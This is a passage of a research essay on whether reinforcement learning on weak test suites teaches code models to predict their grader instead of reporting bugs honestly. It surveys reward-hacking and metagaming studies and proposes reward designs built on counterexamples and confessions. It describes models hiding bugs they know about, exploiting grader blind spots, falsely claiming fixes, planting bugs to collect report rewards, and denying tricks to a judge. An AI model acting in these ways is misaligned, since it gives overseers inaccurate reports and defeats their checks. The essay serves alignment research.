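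Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), puts more weight on the errors. His example, in Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, is an AI that learns what a strawberry is from a person who presses a button whenever she sees one. The strawberry causes her to see it, which causes her to press the button. A concept later in this chain predicts the button presses better because it accounts for what can go wrong on the way. If she slips on a banana peel and presses the button by accident, a model has to include the peel to predict that label. The best predictor of the labels is therefore always a model of what causes the button to be pressed.

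The chain in code runs from the program's behaviour on all inputs, to its behaviour on the tested inputs, to the test result, to the reward. Yudkowsky adds that an AI which experiments to find out what people meant will always get evidence for the concept later in the chain, because people also press the button for a convincing plastic strawberry. Reinforcement learning is this kind of experiment. When a model gives both verdicts on the same buggy program that passes its tests, "works" earns more reward than "broken" every time. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky describes the systematic errors of human raters as "regular, compactly describable, predictable", a description that fits the errors of a short test suite at least as well.

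The best reply is that this argument is about the best possible predictor, which training doesn't always find. Yudkowsky grants part of this in his Arbital essay. He writes that the problem "doesn't seem impossible to navigate" and suggests limiting how complicated the learned concept can become, or keeping everything the model learns about the labeller separate from what it learns about strawberries. He expects such limits to fail for a sufficiently advanced AI, which could still build a model of the labeller into its concept of a strawberry. Christiano and colleagues think they and Yudkowsky are describing the same problem and disagree mainly about which part to work on first.

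Yudkowsky also proposes a toy experiment in which a stand-in for the labeller "sometimes make[s] mistakes in a regular way". Weak tests are such a stand-in, and developers already use them. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) creates the reverse case by training models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appears in a question.

In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, Alex Turner argues that a reward doesn't have to describe exactly what the developer wants, though much of this debate assumes it does. He sees reward as a tool for strengthening some of a model's habits of thought, writing that "loss functions chisel circuits into networks". For example, a trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may start by rewarding it for lifting its front paws, although that isn't the final goal. Turner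 thinks a reward that can't be fooled is unnecessary, and harder to achieve than alignment itself.

A model could therefore learn to assess its own code honestly from rewards that are only mostly right. In the SWE-Gym example, the tests label 87 of 100 programs correctly. When the model gives a true verdict on one of those, the reward strengthens the reasoning behind it, which may be a habit of checking the program and reporting the result. Once that habit is strong, the wrong labels on the other 13 may not be enough to replace it with a habit of guessing what the tests cover.

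But the other 13 labels also shape the model, and they don't cancel out as random errors might, since they all reward silence about the same kinds of bug. Turner's argument gives a reason to doubt that the model must end up predicting the grader, but no reason to expect honesty on the programs where the labels punish it. The theorem by Friedl and colleagues is compatible with his view because it rules out a guarantee of honesty but leaves open how often honesty will emerge.

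The pressure grows with the number of bugs the model notices. Suppose a model notices four of the 13 false positives and correctly judges every program outside those 13. If it reports all four, it agrees with the tests on 96 of 100 programs. With a reward of +1 for each agreement and −1 for each disagreement, it earns an average of 0.92, while a model that predicts the tests perfectly earns 1. If the honest model notices and reports all 13, its average falls to 0.74. The gain from abandoning honesty therefore rises from 0.08 to 0.26 with the same tests.

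*Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* supports the view that the amount of error matters. It argues that with perfect labels, a model is more likely to learn to work out the answer than to predict what people think, because the prediction adds a step. The more human biases the labels contain, the more likely the model is to learn to predict what people think. If the same is true of tests, there may be a level of error below which models still report bugs honestly, but this argument can't be used to find that level.

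*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries to use a model's ability to predict its evaluator. It trains a model under evaluators ranging from poor to good and tells it how good each one is, in the hope that the model will behave as it would for an ideal evaluator when asked. For code, a developer could grade the same reports with 3, 30 or 300 tests, state the number each time, and later ask for a report as if the tests covered every valid input. Training never includes a suite that complete, so the method relies on the model extending the pattern to bugs that even the strongest tests missed.

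## Whether training teaches a model to predict the grader

A reward that favours predicting the test results matters only if training produces that behaviour. There is little direct evidence on whether it does, because most studies of flawed graders reward a model for its answers, not for its judgement of them.

### One group of reports

Suppose the leap-year function that checks only divisibility by 4 has passed its tests, and the model writes eight reports on it. Six say that the function works and two say that it is broken. A report earns 1 if it agrees with the tests and 0 if it doesn't, so the average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. GRPO scores the reports as follows:

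| Report | Number | Reward | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The function works" | 6 | 1 | +0.58 |
| "The function is broken" | 2 | 0 | −1.73 |

Training penalizes each accurate report three times as strongly as it rewards each false one, because accurate reports are rarer in this group. Both the penalty and the reward apply to the whole text of a report, so if the model works out what the function returns for 1900 before giving an accurate verdict, training makes that check less likely too.

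On a wrong program that fails the tests, the same split of verdicts would give +1.73 to "broken" and −0.58 to "works". A model that can't distinguish wrong programs that fail the tests from those that pass is pushed towards both verdicts, and if the tests catch most bugs, the push towards "broken" is stronger overall. To learn to hide the missed bugs in particular, the model has to pick up something that distinguishes them.

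The model also learns only from groups in which the reports differ. If it reports this bug 95% of the time, all eight reports will be "broken" in about two groups out of three, and it will learn nothing from those groups. In the remaining third, at least one report will be "works", and a lone false report gets a score of +2.65. Training can therefore still push a mostly honest model toward false reports.

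Suppose instead that the reward is for code alone and the model writes eight programs for the leap-year task. Three are correct, two are wrong but pass, and three fail. All five passing programs score +0.77 and the three failures score −1.29. As Zhang points out, this reward does not distinguish a false positive from a correct program in the same group. It gives the model no incentive to replace correct programs with wrong ones that pass, whereas a self-assessment reward scores the false report higher than the true one. Results from training on code rewards may therefore understate the effect on self-assessment.

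### Why random errors average out

Suppose a model judges the same broken program ten times during training. If the grader reverses 20% of its results at random, eight of the ten labels will be right on average, so answering "broken" earns more total reward than answering "working". If a weak test suite misses the bug, all ten labels are wrong.

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) measured how much random error training tolerates. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write code for MBPP exercises and sometimes reversed every test result for a group of programs. They redrew these errors each time an exercise came up. With 20% of groups reversed, the model's score stayed within 1 point of its score after training without reversals, although the 95% interval includes losses of up to 2.9 points. At 30% the loss was about 2 points, and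 at 40% performance dropped substantially.

Much of this tolerance follows from the algebra. Reversing a whole group changes the sign of every score in it, so reversing a share p of groups multiplies the average score by (1 − 2p). When 20% of groups are reversed, the training signal keeps its direction and 60% of its original strength. Grading errors that affected individual programs did more damage than those that affected whole groups, even at a rate of 10%. Plesner and colleagues state that their random errors do not model a grader's persistent blind spots.

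*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) gives a general theory for random grading errors. It defines J as the share of correct programs that the grader accepts minus the share of wrong programs that it accepts. This equals 1 − r − m, the factor that multiplies c in the formula for P(pass). The theory predicts that when J is positive, training eventually removes the wrong programs, and errors only slow it down. It also predicts that the model learns nothing when J is zero, and that wrong programs replace correct ones when J is negative. Training a 3-billion-parameter model on Python tasks with artificial grading errors reproduced the change of direction at zero.

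For verdicts on broken programs, the corresponding quantity is 1 − 2m, where m is the rate at which the tests miss the bug. It is 0.58 at the average miss rate of 21%, but −1 for a bug that the tests always miss, such as the leap-year bug under the four original tests. In that case, training pushes the model toward wrongly calling the program correct.

### Errors that a model can exploit

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted systematic errors in a grader for sums of long decimal numbers. In one set of experiments, the grader accepted any response, right or wrong, that contained a chosen word. The model's accuracy after training depended heavily on the word. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of grader errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report that 85.6% of answers were correct after training without the planted errors, 64.3% when the word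 was "Certainly", and 0.6% when it was "python".

Models rewarded for saying "Certainly" opened with it and mostly still did the sum properly, but those rewarded for saying "python" wrote a piece of code and invented its output instead of just adding the word to their usual answers. Egashira and colleagues conclude that the result depends on how often a model already shows the rewarded behaviour and on whether that behaviour tends to go with right answers.

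The grader's initial error rate poorly predicted how well the trained models did. In another experiment, the grader accepted any answer close enough to the right one. Egashira and colleagues then halved the accepted range by allowing errors in only one direction. The grader made fewer mistakes at the start, but the trained models did worse, probably because the reward consistently pushed them to guess too high or too low.

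Using a perfect grader at every tenth step was enough to fix most of the milder failures. Preventing a collapse required using it at every second step, and even then the model usually kept the rewarded habit and combined it with correct reasoning.

When a model assesses its own code, it can earn undeserved reward by answering "works", which models already do often, so it doesn't have to discover an unusual behavior during training. Learning when the false answer will be rewarded is harder. Gupta and Joshi note that the models didn't exploit a planted word that earned the reward only half the time. A model that can't tell which bugs the tests miss may likewise gain too little reward from false reports to learn to make them.

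Gupta and Joshi conclude from their 58 studies that whether a model can exploit an error matters more than how often the error occurs. Their evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

### Training on MBPP with weak and strong tests

Those experiments used artificial errors, while Zhang tested the errors that a real test suite makes. He chose the main analysis before collecting the data. He trained two versions of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder on the same 250 MBPP exercises. One version earned its reward from the few original tests, and the other from the much larger set of extra tests in MBPP+. Everything else was the same, and each version had five training runs of 400 steps. Zhang then scored both versions with extra tests on 292 exercises they had not trained on.

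The version trained on strong tests scored 0.20 percentage points higher, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to +0.74. Zhang had decided in advance to count a gap of less than 1.5 points as harmless. The version trained on weak tests received 8.37 points more reward during training, so the weak tests exaggerated its progress without measurably harming its ability. However, training raised scores on the unseen MBPP exercises by only 2 to 3 points. The interval allows a loss of 0.7 points, which would be a large part of that gain.

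The share of false positives among rewarded programs also stayed flat, at 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. Zhang repeated the experiment with two other models of 1 to 1.3 billion parameters, and the share was flat in one and fell slightly in the other. He then trained these two models for 800 steps and again found no growth. The result for the smaller model is inconclusive, because the test would probably have missed a rise of four percentage points.

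The extra tests have faults of their own, so Zhang audited all 2,821 false positives that had earned a reward in the main experiment. He confirmed 47.57% as real bugs (95% interval 36% to 61%), or about 7% of all the programs that the weak tests rewarded. The confirmed share was 68.84% at first and fell as Zhang added rules for excusing a program. For the other two models, the confirmed share was 45.37% and 62.78%.

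Zhang found little sign that the models had learned to exploit the tests. He looked at 11 cases in which false positives kept producing the same wrong output. In nine of them, the untrained models' false positives produced that output at least as often as the trained models' did. On the exercise with the most persistent real bug, no two of the 55 confirmed wrong programs were the same. It seems the weak tests rewarded mistakes the models already made, and training didn't make those mistakes more common. Training also didn't make the models noticeably less confident in their false positives than in their correct programs.

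These results provide little evidence about self-assessment. The experiment rewarded only the code, and a false positive scores no higher than a correct program in the same group, so the share of false positives should stay roughly flat. Models this small also mostly fail to detect such bugs, so they have few accurate reports to suppress. Zhang's counts also imply that each run used each exercise only about three times in 400 steps, which gave the model little chance to learn what that exercise's tests miss.

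Even for code rewards, weak tests may not always be harmless. The SWE-Gym experiment with a 9-billion-parameter model also found almost no benefit from stronger tests. But *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026), a study of models trained on their own filtered programs, changes only the filter and attributes the difference in results to its precision, the share of accepted programs that are correct.

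### Rewards for flawed verdicts

One experiment in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* comes closer to self-assessment because it rewards the model's verdict on an answer. A 7-billion-parameter model sees a one-digit addition problem with a proposed answer and says whether the answer is correct. The reward is 1 for rejecting a wrong answer and between 0.5 and 1.5 for approving one, depending on how lenient the simulated evaluator is.

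Before training, the model approved a wrong answer in 47.4% of the problems and made no other errors. After ordinary training, the figure was 47.9%. If the leniency levels were evenly spread, a false approval earned as much reward on average as an honest rejection, so training did not favor either one.

In other runs, the researchers told the model how lenient the evaluator was each time. When they then described an evaluator stricter than any in training, false approvals fell to 21.6% on average, and rose again as the description became more lenient. In six of the nine runs, training had taught the model to adjust its verdict to the grader, on problems that need only one-digit addition. In the other three, the model kept approving wrong answers. In code, nobody tells the model how thorough the hidden tests are, so it would have to work that out from the rewards.

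Training can also fail to produce the behaviour a reward favours. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), a 14-billion-parameter model answered trivia questions under a reward like the one Damani and colleagues use. Over 437 steps, its average stated confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93, although only 69% to 81% of its answers were right. These runs were lightly tuned, so a more careful attempt might have succeeded. Hathidara also describes three runs with another training method in which the confidence output collapsed to a constant, so there were no differences in reward to learn from.

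The small reward for calibration may explain the trivia result. If the model had lowered every report from 0.92 to its actual accuracy of about 0.76, it would have gained less than 0.03 per answer on average. The difference in reward between a right and a wrong answer was about 1.84, so the gain from calibration was hard to detect among much larger differences. In the leap-year example, the model gains 0.32, more than ten times as much, by reporting the chance of passing instead of the chance that the code is correct.

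The instructions can make the problem worse. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) prompts its models for the probability that their answer is correct, but also instructs them to consider "ambiguities in answer or grading" and to score as many points as possible. A model that follows these instructions is already partly predicting the grader.

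The effects of flawed labels on training can vary widely. Gupta and Joshi describe a study by Zhu and Kang, who replaced the reference answers to mathematics problems with wrong answers that the model itself had given. The model lost 1.5 points on average with 10% of the labels replaced, and 9.8 with all of them replaced. A correction designed for random errors failed on these labels even when it used the true error rate. Gupta and Joshi also describe a study in which researchers planted eight biases in a language model that graded answers. The model being trained learned to exploit six of them, after between 68 and 478 steps, but never exploited the other two. If the blind spots of a test suite behave similarly, a model may learn to exploit some of them within an ordinary training run and miss others entirely.

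### Learning from a weaker teacher

There is also evidence that a model can become more accurate than its training labels. In 2023 Burns and colleagues trained a strong model on labels from a much weaker one, a set-up called weak-to-strong generalization. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) recounts that a GPT-4-level model learned from a GPT-2-level model and recovered a substantial part of the performance gap between the two. A code model trained on weak tests might similarly become better than the tests at judging code.

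One explanation from later work is that this happens when the student stops training before it has fully learned the teacher's errors. If the same applies to self-assessment, a model would first learn to recognize broken programs and only later learn which of them pass the tests, so a developer could stop training in between. Nobody seems to have tested this on code.

Students still learn some of their weak teacher's errors, and *Trust Functions* (2026) notes that they do worse than models trained on correct labels. It proposes learning which of the teacher's labels to trust. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) proposes choosing weak teachers by what the student inherits from them instead of by their accuracy. By that standard, a test suite with errors a model can't learn would be better than one with slightly fewer errors that the model can learn.

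Weak-to-strong training also puts less pressure on a model to predict the grader than reinforcement learning on verdicts does. The student copies a fixed set of labels, whereas a model in reinforcement learning tries both verdicts on the same program and learns to give the one that earns more reward. The measurement tampering benchmarks that Roger and colleagues built in the same year are closer to the code problem in one respect, because their labels are wrong in a consistent way on some programs, but the classifiers trained on them also learn from fixed labels.

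### Reasoning about graders in larger models

The training experiments above mostly used small models. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, published by OpenAI in March 2026, provides evidence from larger ones. It uses "metagaming" to mean reasoning about how a task is scored or monitored when scoring or monitoring is not part of the scenario the task describes. The paper examines the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 at successive points in the reinforcement learning meant to improve its abilities, before any safety training.

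Metagaming became more common on tests of both ability and alignment. On the alignment tests, the share of attempts in which the model said it was probably being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the trend, because metagaming also rose on a task where reasoning length hardly changed.

One of the tasks closely resembles self-assessment. It tests whether the model falsely claims to have resolved a software issue that it can't resolve. In its reasoning, the model considered whether "hidden tests" would run later and whether they would catch its workaround, which amounts to estimating the miss rate. Metagaming appeared in 62.1% of attempts on this task at the end of the training stage and in 58.3% with the released model.

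A model that reasons about its grader doesn't necessarily act on that reasoning. On a task where the model could falsify its answers to a safety review, metagaming rose during training, but misbehaviour showed no clear net change. The model was also sometimes wrong about what the grader wanted. OpenAI could count only written reasoning, so when metagaming on one task fell from 54.9% to 2.7% by the time of release, the researchers couldn't yet tell whether the model had stopped thinking about the grader or had only stopped writing about it. The study also didn't compare accurate graders with flawed ones, so it can't show whether grading errors caused the increase in metagaming.

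*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, tested whether a model's beliefs about the grader change what it does. The researchers trained two copies of a model on invented papers, news articles and textbooks. In the first copy's documents, graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python, while another authority, such as the user or the developer, prefers ordinary loops. The second copy's documents reverse these preferences. If the first copy uses list comprehensions more often than the second, the model is following the grader over the other authority.

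The researchers applied this test to several checkpoints (saved versions) of o3 from the same kind of training. Later checkpoints tended to side with the grader more than early ones did. When the conflict in the documents was between two other authorities, the difference stayed near zero. To check the method, the researchers also tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained to cheat on its tasks. It preferred the grader's side by 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

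In a further experiment on honesty, some documents described graders that reward finishing a task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and others described the reverse. The model then had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed for a coding task. Its beliefs about the grader made little difference to whether it behaved honestly at the early checkpoint, but a large difference at the late one.

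This is the strongest evidence so far that reinforcement learning can make a model's honesty depend on what it thinks earns reward. It still leaves a gap in the argument about weak tests, because the documents stated what the grader rewards, whereas a model trained on hidden tests would have to infer from its rewards which bugs the tests miss. The late checkpoint also had not yet had safety training, which might weaken the effect. Højmark and colleagues cite signs of similar awareness in newer models. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor that reads the model's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of a sample of training episodes.

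The growth in o3 is compatible with the flat result on MBPP. Zhang's models had around a billion parameters and were trained on 250 short exercises, and he measured how often they wrote false positives, not what they had learned about their tests.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to compare self-assessment training on weak tests with the same training on strong tests. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) trains models to state their confidence on programming tasks and reports less overconfidence, but it compares training methods, not sets of tests.

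Such an experiment could use the method in *Test-Time Self-Play* (2026) to build weak test suites of a chosen strength for programming contest problems. The method starts with a large pool of tests, records which wrong programs each test rejects, and picks a subset that misses about 25%, 50% or 75% of those programs. The full set of official tests can serve as the strong suite.

A researcher could then train several copies of one model to judge the same fixed set of programs, with each copy learning from a different suite. Keeping the programs fixed prevents a model from earning reward by writing code that is easier to judge. One more copy should learn from the strong suite with random errors added, so that the suite wrongly passes as many broken programs as a weak suite does, but different ones each time. This copy would face the same error rate as the copy trained on the weak suite, but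 only the weak suite's errors could be learned and predicted.

The main measurement would be how often each copy says "broken" about new programs that pass the weak suite but fail the strong one. To separate dishonesty from ignorance, the researcher should count only bugs that the model could demonstrate before training, by supplying an input on which the program fails when run. After training, the researcher would ask for the inputs again. A copy that still supplies a failing input but says the program works is predicting the grader. If a copy can no longer find one, training may have weakened its habit of checking, as could happen in the group of eight reports.

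The suite that misses 25% of wrong programs would give the clearest result, because if its misses were random, a model would still get more reward by calling every known bug "broken". If the copy trained on the weak suite reports fewer of the bugs that the tests miss, but still reports the ones they catch, it has learned to predict the tests' errors. If it calls all broken programs "works" more often, it has only learned a general bias toward "works". At a miss rate of 75%, the comparison would reveal less, because even a copy that can't predict the errors gets more reward by calling every known bug "works".

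The experiment would have to be fairly large. For the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall in honest reports from 60% to 50%, the researcher would need about 390 bugs that the model recognizes. If the model recognizes 29% of its false positives, as DeepSeek did on MBPP, the researcher would need more than 1,300 false positives, about six times as many as DeepSeek wrote there. Each test suite would also need several training runs, because identical training on the addition problems taught some copies of a model to follow the grader's description and left others unchanged.

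## Rewarding a bug report for its evidence

Developers who can't improve the tests can still change how they reward a model's reports about the code. Some changes reduce the penalty for a report that contradicts the test results. Others let the model prove that a test result is wrong.

### Remedies from the work on latent knowledge

Christiano and colleagues suggest several ways to cope with wrong labels. The simplest is to penalize only answers that are clearly wrong. A labeller compares each answer with an alternative and gives the answer a loss of 1 if it is unambiguously worse and 0 otherwise.

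When a program fails a fair test, that is good evidence that the verdict "works" is wrong. But passing the tests never clearly refutes "broken", because the tests may not check for the bug. A strict version of the rule would therefore penalize only "works", and a model could avoid every penalty by calling all its programs broken.

Christiano and colleagues also propose training an AI critic to point out how a label might be wrong. The labeller withholds the label if the critic's objection is convincing, which Christiano and colleagues accept as long as enough confident labels remain. For the leap-year function, the critic might note that no test uses a century year, and the developer would then drop the label. However, most of the remaining labels would come from well-tested programs, where an honest model and one that predicts the grader give the same answers. The critic therefore removes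 a penalty for honesty without rewarding honesty, unless it can identify a failing input and so correct the label.

Another of their proposals is to recheck or discard surprising labels. In code, an obvious example is a passing label on a program that the model flagged as broken. In Zhang's test on MBPP, DeepSeek flagged 17% of its passing solutions, so a developer would recheck only those. About 27% of these checks would find a wrong label, compared with 15% for passing programs chosen at random. Discarding the labels unchecked would take less work, but the model would then not be penalized for false alarms.

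A model that never gives a warning never triggers a recheck, so the developer also needs to audit some programs that the model says work. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) compares ways to choose which passing answers to recheck when a reliable verifier is too expensive to run on all of them. One design starts with the groups that have the fewest passing answers, and another picks groups at random. When the verifier catches a false pass, the reward for that answer is replaced. Bottman and Oblomkov report that in 33 of 39 runs, a calculation made before training correctly predicted whether the design would suppress cheating.

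### Partial credit for "broken"

A milder version of the forgiving rule gives "broken" a reward of 1 if the tests fail and 0.5 if they pass. "Works" still earns 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The expected rewards are

"broken": 1 − 0.5 × P(pass)

"works": P(pass)

The verdict "broken" now earns a higher average reward whenever P(pass) is below two thirds, up from the previous threshold of one half. In the leap-year example, where P(pass) is 0.62, the honest verdict earns 0.69 on average and the false one earns 0.62.

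The same rule encourages false alarms when the tests are good. If the tests miss only 10% of bugs and never reject correct code, a model that gives its program a 60% chance of being correct should give it a 64% chance of passing. On average, it earns 0.68 for calling the program broken and 0.64 for saying it works.

If a verdict of "broken" earns credit h when the tests pass, "works" becomes the better verdict once P(pass) exceeds 1/(2 − h). The table shows this threshold for different values of h.

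| Credit (h) | Threshold for P(pass) | "Broken" pays below this c if m = 0.1 | "Broken" pays below this c if m = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.44 | never |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.17 |
| 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | always, unless c = 1 | always, unless c = 1 |

A developer who wants the model to say "broken" exactly when it thinks the code is more likely wrong than right should set the credit h to 2m/(1 + m), where m is the miss rate. For a miss rate of one third, this gives a credit of 0.5. No single credit suits a whole training set, because the miss rate on SWE-Gym ranges from about 4% on hard tasks to 65% on easy ones. With a credit of 0.5, a model that can tell the tests will miss a particular bug still earns more for hiding it (1) than for reporting it (0.5).

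The rule can also have no effect under standard GRPO. The earlier group of eight reports on one passing program had six "works" reports and two "broken" reports. Partial credit changes their rewards from 1 and 0 to 1 and 0.5. This halves both the gap between the rewards and the standard deviation by which GRPO divides, so the scores are still +0.58 and −1.73. The credit makes a difference only if the developer drops that division, as Bottman and Oblomkov do, or puts reports on different programs in the same group.

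### Reports backed by a counterexample

Suppose the model reports that the leap-year function is wrong for 1900. The grader runs the function on 1900 and gets "true", while a reference solution returns "false". The grader can now reward the report even though the program passed every hidden test.

The model in the example gives a 5% chance that the task excludes 1900, so its report has a 95% chance of succeeding. If a successful counterexample earns 1, the report earns 0.95 on average and "works" earns 0.62. If the model were certain that the program would pass, "works" would earn 1, slightly more than the report. Raising the reward for a successful counterexample to 1.1 would increase the honest report's average to about 1.05.

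*Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward of this kind to train ARBITER, a 35-billion-parameter model that judges programs other models wrote for programming contests. ARBITER can run code but sees neither the hidden tests nor a reference solution. It submits a verdict, a diagnosis and a short program that prints one input. If the input is legal and makes the judged program fail, ARBITER earns most of its reward. If ARBITER rejects a faulty program without making it fail, the reward is at most 0.2. A successful counterexample earns an extra 0.10 when the program had passed the official tests, which brings the total above the reward of 1 for agreeing with the tests.

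Deng and colleagues chose this design partly because rewarding the verdict alone worked badly. Because 85% of the training programs were faulty, the model could earn reward by rejecting programs without checking them. Its tool calls fell from 4.9 per program to less than one, and its accuracy on new programs stayed between 56% and 58%.

With the evidence-based reward, the share of faulty programs the model could break rose from 41% to 63%. The most relevant test used 1,046 submissions that had passed a contest site's standard tests before another user found a bug in them. Training raised ARBITER's success on these from 31% to 51%, and GPT-5.5 reached 77% without running any code. Strong models can therefore demonstrate many bugs that tests miss, at least in contest programs written by someone else. ARBITER also broke two programs that had received full marks on the official tests of a US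 olympiad. One used 0 to mean "no limit given", although 0 was a legal limit, and a 14-byte input exposed the bug.

Even with the extra 0.10, a model that is sure the tests accept a program earns more by agreeing with them unless its counterexamples work about nine times in ten. On the 1,046 submissions, only about 70% of ARBITER's legal inputs broke the program.

### How much to pay for a counterexample

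Bottman and Oblomkov measured what happens when a counterexample earns too little or too much. They trained two models of 3 to 4 billion parameters to judge short Python functions under their scheme, in which only a "buggy" verdict needs proof. The payoff ratio in the table is the average reward for trying a counterexample, based on the model's success rate before training, divided by the reward for answering "correct". Each cell gives the results for Qwen2.5-Coder and Phi-3.5-mini from one training run per model at each ratio.

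| Payoff ratio | Buggy functions reported | Correct functions called correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66%, 65% | 80%, 74% |
| 0.95 | 0%, 3% | 100%, 100% |
| 2 | 74%, 66% | 79%, 78% |
| 3 | 93%, 87% | 45%, 52% |

When the ratio was just under 1, bug reports almost disappeared. At 3, the models called about half of the correct functions buggy, even though those reports could never earn a reward. Bottman and Oblomkov attribute this to spillover, where training that favours "buggy" on broken programs also makes that verdict more likely on correct ones. At the best ratio, a counterexample earned nearly three times as much as "correct", and the models reported only slightly more bugs than before training.

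They studied the collapse more closely on a logic task in which the model says whether a statement follows from given rules. Ten models had almost stopped giving the honest verdict. A probe fitted to the model's internal activity before training could still distinguish the two kinds of problem, with an AUC between 0.92 and 0.99, so the models had kept the information even though they rarely reported it.

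Checking the evidence also improved the model's ability to produce it. On the logic task, its success rate rose from 77% to about 86% in runs that started slightly below a ratio of 1, which sometimes let honesty recover. As a control, Bottman and Oblomkov rewarded honest verdicts at random, with the same average reward at the start. Across nine pairs of runs that began below 1, honesty held or recovered in five of the runs with the real check and collapsed in all nine controls. They suggest starting with a large reward and reducing it once the model is good enough at proving its claims.

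### Deciding whether the output is wrong

A reference solution settles most disputes, but it can contain the same bug. If the reference for the leap-year task copied Excel, it would return "true" for 1900, and the grader would reject an accurate report.

A reference can also differ from the model's program in ways that the task allows. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), an auditor overturned 26.8% of the passing patches on SWE-bench Verified by writing tests that the reference fix passed and the agent's patch failed. Yao and colleagues also required that the task description call for the tested behaviour, and they found 7.6% of passing submissions wrong on that benchmark. The two audits covered different patches, but harmless differences probably explain part of the gap. A reward that counted these differences as bugs would train a model to report them.

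Invalid inputs cause a similar problem. Two correct leap-year functions may disagree about the year −4 if the task doesn't mention negative years. Deng and colleagues paid experienced competitive programmers to write an input checker for each of 39 contest problems. Bottman and Oblomkov accept any input on which the reference runs. This is cheaper, but it could reward a report about an input outside the task.

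Without a reference, someone has to judge the output against the specification. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI judges can do this. Ten models searched 20 open-source projects for bugs, and their findings were compared with 2,457 bugs that the maintainers fixed over the following 18 months. At most 8.1% of any model's findings matched a fix. But a panel of other models, told to demonstrate each bug on a realistic input, confirmed 84% of the unmatched findings. A reward that used the maintainers' fixes as labels would have penalized mostly accurate reports.

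The researchers also graded 180 findings themselves. In 49 cases, the researchers, the panel, or both reached no verdict. In the rest, they agreed 93% of the time. The reliability of the reports varied by model. The panel confirmed 64% to 73% of the findings from three of the models and 89% to 95% of those from the others.

Even accurate reports may be of little use. Paina and colleagues estimate that, at the maintainers' current pace, more than two thirds of the real bugs the models found would remain unfixed for at least a decade. A developer who gives a model the same reward for every proven bug may get many reports about trivial ones.

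### Doubts without an example

A model that suspects a bug may be unable to find an input that triggers it. *VIBEPASS* (2026) told models that a program was faulty and asked for a test that exposed the fault. On average, 86.4% of the inputs were valid, but the models produced a test that exposed the fault only 61.3% of the time. Some stronger models did worse when they had to write a test even if they had little confidence in it.

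ARBITER's results show how many accurate reports a strict rule could discard. Of 1,046 faulty submissions that had passed the standard tests, it rejected 83% but broke only 51%. Any rejection would have been correct, so some of those it made without breaking the program may have been lucky guesses. The rest were accurate reports that would have earned almost nothing under such a rule.

The grader could do part of the search itself. If the model reports doubt about century years, the grader can run the function on 1900, 2000 and 2100 and reward the model if any result is wrong. This works for doubts about a particular kind of input, but not for a general concern that the design is fragile.

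### Bugs planted in order to be reported

If proving a bug earns a large reward, a model that writes its own programs can earn it by putting bugs in them. Suppose that passing the tests earns 1, an accepted report earns 1, and training credits the total to both the program and the report. A correct program with the report "works" earns 2. A program with a bug that the tests miss also earns 2 if the model doesn't mention the bug, because the grader can't distinguish the two programs.

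To make honestly reporting that bug worthwhile, the developer must set the total reward above 2. But then the model earns more reward by planting such a bug and reporting it than by writing correct code. If the developer instead withdraws the reward for passing once the model has proved the bug, the total falls below 2 and the model again earns more by staying silent. No set of rewards avoids both problems as long as code with a hidden bug earns the same as correct code.

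Random audits can break this tie. If an audit exposes the hidden bug in one case out of ten and cancels both rewards, staying silent earns 1.8 on average, while correct code still earns 2. The developer can then set the total reward for an honest report at 1.9, more than for silence but less than for correct code.

The other solution is to keep the reward for the report from influencing how the model writes code. Deng and colleagues do this by having ARBITER judge programs that other models wrote. When a model assesses its own code, the developer can apply the report's reward only to the text of the report.

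### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method that separates the rewards in this way. After the model has answered, a further message asks it for a confession. In it, the model lists the explicit and implicit instructions its answer should have met, says whether it met each one, and names any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty, and this score never affects the reward for the answer. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares the confession to an anonymous tip line where a model can turn itself in and keep what it gained from cheating.

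The judge has no ground-truth labels. It rewards a structured account, backed by evidence, of what the model believes it did. As OpenAI points out, a developer who already knew an answer broke a rule could simply penalize the answer. Because the judge doesn't need labels, the developer can also train confessions on ordinary tasks, not only tasks built to test honesty.

The method relies on honesty being the easiest way to earn the reward. Barak and colleagues give the example of a coding task so hard that an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a trick has a 50% chance of fooling the grader. Training on the task reward then favours the trick. In the confession, denying the trick might also fool the judge half the time. But the model can instead admit the trick and show exactly how it worked, which earns more reward on average if it convinces the judge more than half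 the time.

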